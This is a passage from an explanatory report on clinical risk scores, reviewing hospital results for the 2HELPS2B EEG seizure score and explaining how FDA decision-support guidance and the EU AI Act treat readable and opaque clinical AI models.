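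Two US hospital groups have since reported the results of introducing the score. Whalen, Aseem and colleagues (2022), in *Application of the 2HELPS2B Score for Seizure Detection in the ICU*, studied 235 patients at the University of North Carolina. The intensive care doctor and the EEG specialist discussed the score every day. Recording times fell in all risk groups, significantly in the low-risk group. Seizure detection stayed the same in the low- and medium-risk groups but dropped markedly in the high-risk group, which was too small to show whether shorter recordings had missed seizures. The team published an article on its work in 2025, according to UNC School of Medicine's *Paper Alert Implementation of 2HELPS2B Seizure Risk Score*.

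In January 2025, Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues added the score and its recommended recording time to EEG reports at three Texas campuses, then compared the next four months with the previous two (*Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*, 2025).

| Score | Average hours before | Average hours after | Recommended hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4 | 16.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 27.6 | 22.0 | 12 |
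| 2 | 30.8 | 26.0 | 24 |

Valaparla and colleagues report a 22.5% reduction in recording time. That matches the drop from 28 hours in December, the month before the launch, to 21.7 hours in February, the lowest month after it. The table's averages give an overall reduction of 15%, or about 19% after adjusting for the later patients' higher scores. The study had no comparison hospital, so some of the change may have had other causes.

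All 18 patients who had seizures after the launch scored above 2, which supports using the score to identify low-risk patients. But shorter recordings are also less likely to catch a seizure.

Patients with a score of 0 still had more than 16 hours of recording, although the score recommended one hour. Sound medical judgment may be part of the reason, since many of the longest recordings were of intensive care patients after a cardiac arrest, when doctors may use the EEG to judge the chance of recovery. Struck and colleagues had left such patients out of their validation study. A readable score with clear advice can change practice even if doctors don't follow it closely.

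2HELPS2B had several advantages besides being readable. It needs only six facts, most of which EEG specialists already report, and it had passed a test at several hospitals. It also recommends a specific action, whereas a doctor given a diabetes score of 0.61 must still decide what to do.

Hospitals also adopt models that people cannot read directly. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a neural network system that began recommending insulin doses, with explanations, at Zhongshan Hospital in China in December 2022.

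### What US regulators ask

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision support software as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which programs a 2016 law exempts. In the version of January 29, 2026, FDA lists four criteria, all of which an exempt program must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing or continuous glucose readings.
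2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports the decisions of health professionals without replacing their judgment.
4. It lets them independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the program.

A readable rule base can still fail FDA's criteria. The diabetes rule for the 52-year-old woman uses one laboratory result and her BMI, so it could meet the first two. The 180 rules of Wang and colleagues use vital signs recorded every second to warn of danger within three hours. They would probably fail the first criterion because they analyse a continuous signal, and the fourth because staff would have little time to review the reasons. FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion. For example, it still regulates a program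 that predicts heart problems in the next 24 hours as a device.

Covington's legal commentary *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that FDA still has not defined when a decision is time-critical. Developers of systems that give a day's warning, for example, may not know whether they need FDA's permission to sell them.

The fourth criterion does not require a readable model. FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the program, including the general method, the data and the results of validation studies, so that doctors can judge whether it suits their patients. This applies even to complex or proprietary programs. A neural network could therefore meet the recommendation, but printing a program's rules without any information about its data or accuracy would not be enough.

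The FDA states that doctors benefit from seeing how the program applied its logic to the patient, which a weighted rule base can show directly. The program should also report missing or unexpected values. A diabetes classifier would fail to do this if it treated a missing insulin test as a zero without warning the doctor.

The four criteria are part of the law, but the guidance is not legally binding. If a program fails the criteria, FDA can regulate it as a device, but the program is not banned.

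The FDA also warns that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, increases when decisions are urgent. The experiments with clinicians suggest that it also occurs outside emergencies, so doctors who have the chance to review a recommendation may still review it poorly.

### What the EU AI Act asks

The EU AI Act places extra duties on AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI in medical devices that need approval from an outside body, and certain listed uses, such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

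Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it properly. Developers must also provide instructions that cover the system's accuracy, limits and known risks. The instructions must describe any features that help explain the output, but only where applicable. Bergomi and colleagues overstate the requirement when they write that the Act will require any AI system in clinical practice to explain its reasoning to users. They cite a source from 2021, three years before the EU adopted the final text.

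Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. The article mentions interpretation tools as one way to help them, so a neural network with post-hoc explanations could comply.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that seriously affect them. The explanation must describe the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including emergency triage, but not medical devices in general.

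Neither US nor EU law requires a readable model. A hospital using a hybrid classifier could show a doctor which rules applied and let the doctor override the result, which would help with oversight. Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a high-risk hybrid would still have to document its accuracy and manage its risks, as the developer of a high-risk neural network would.
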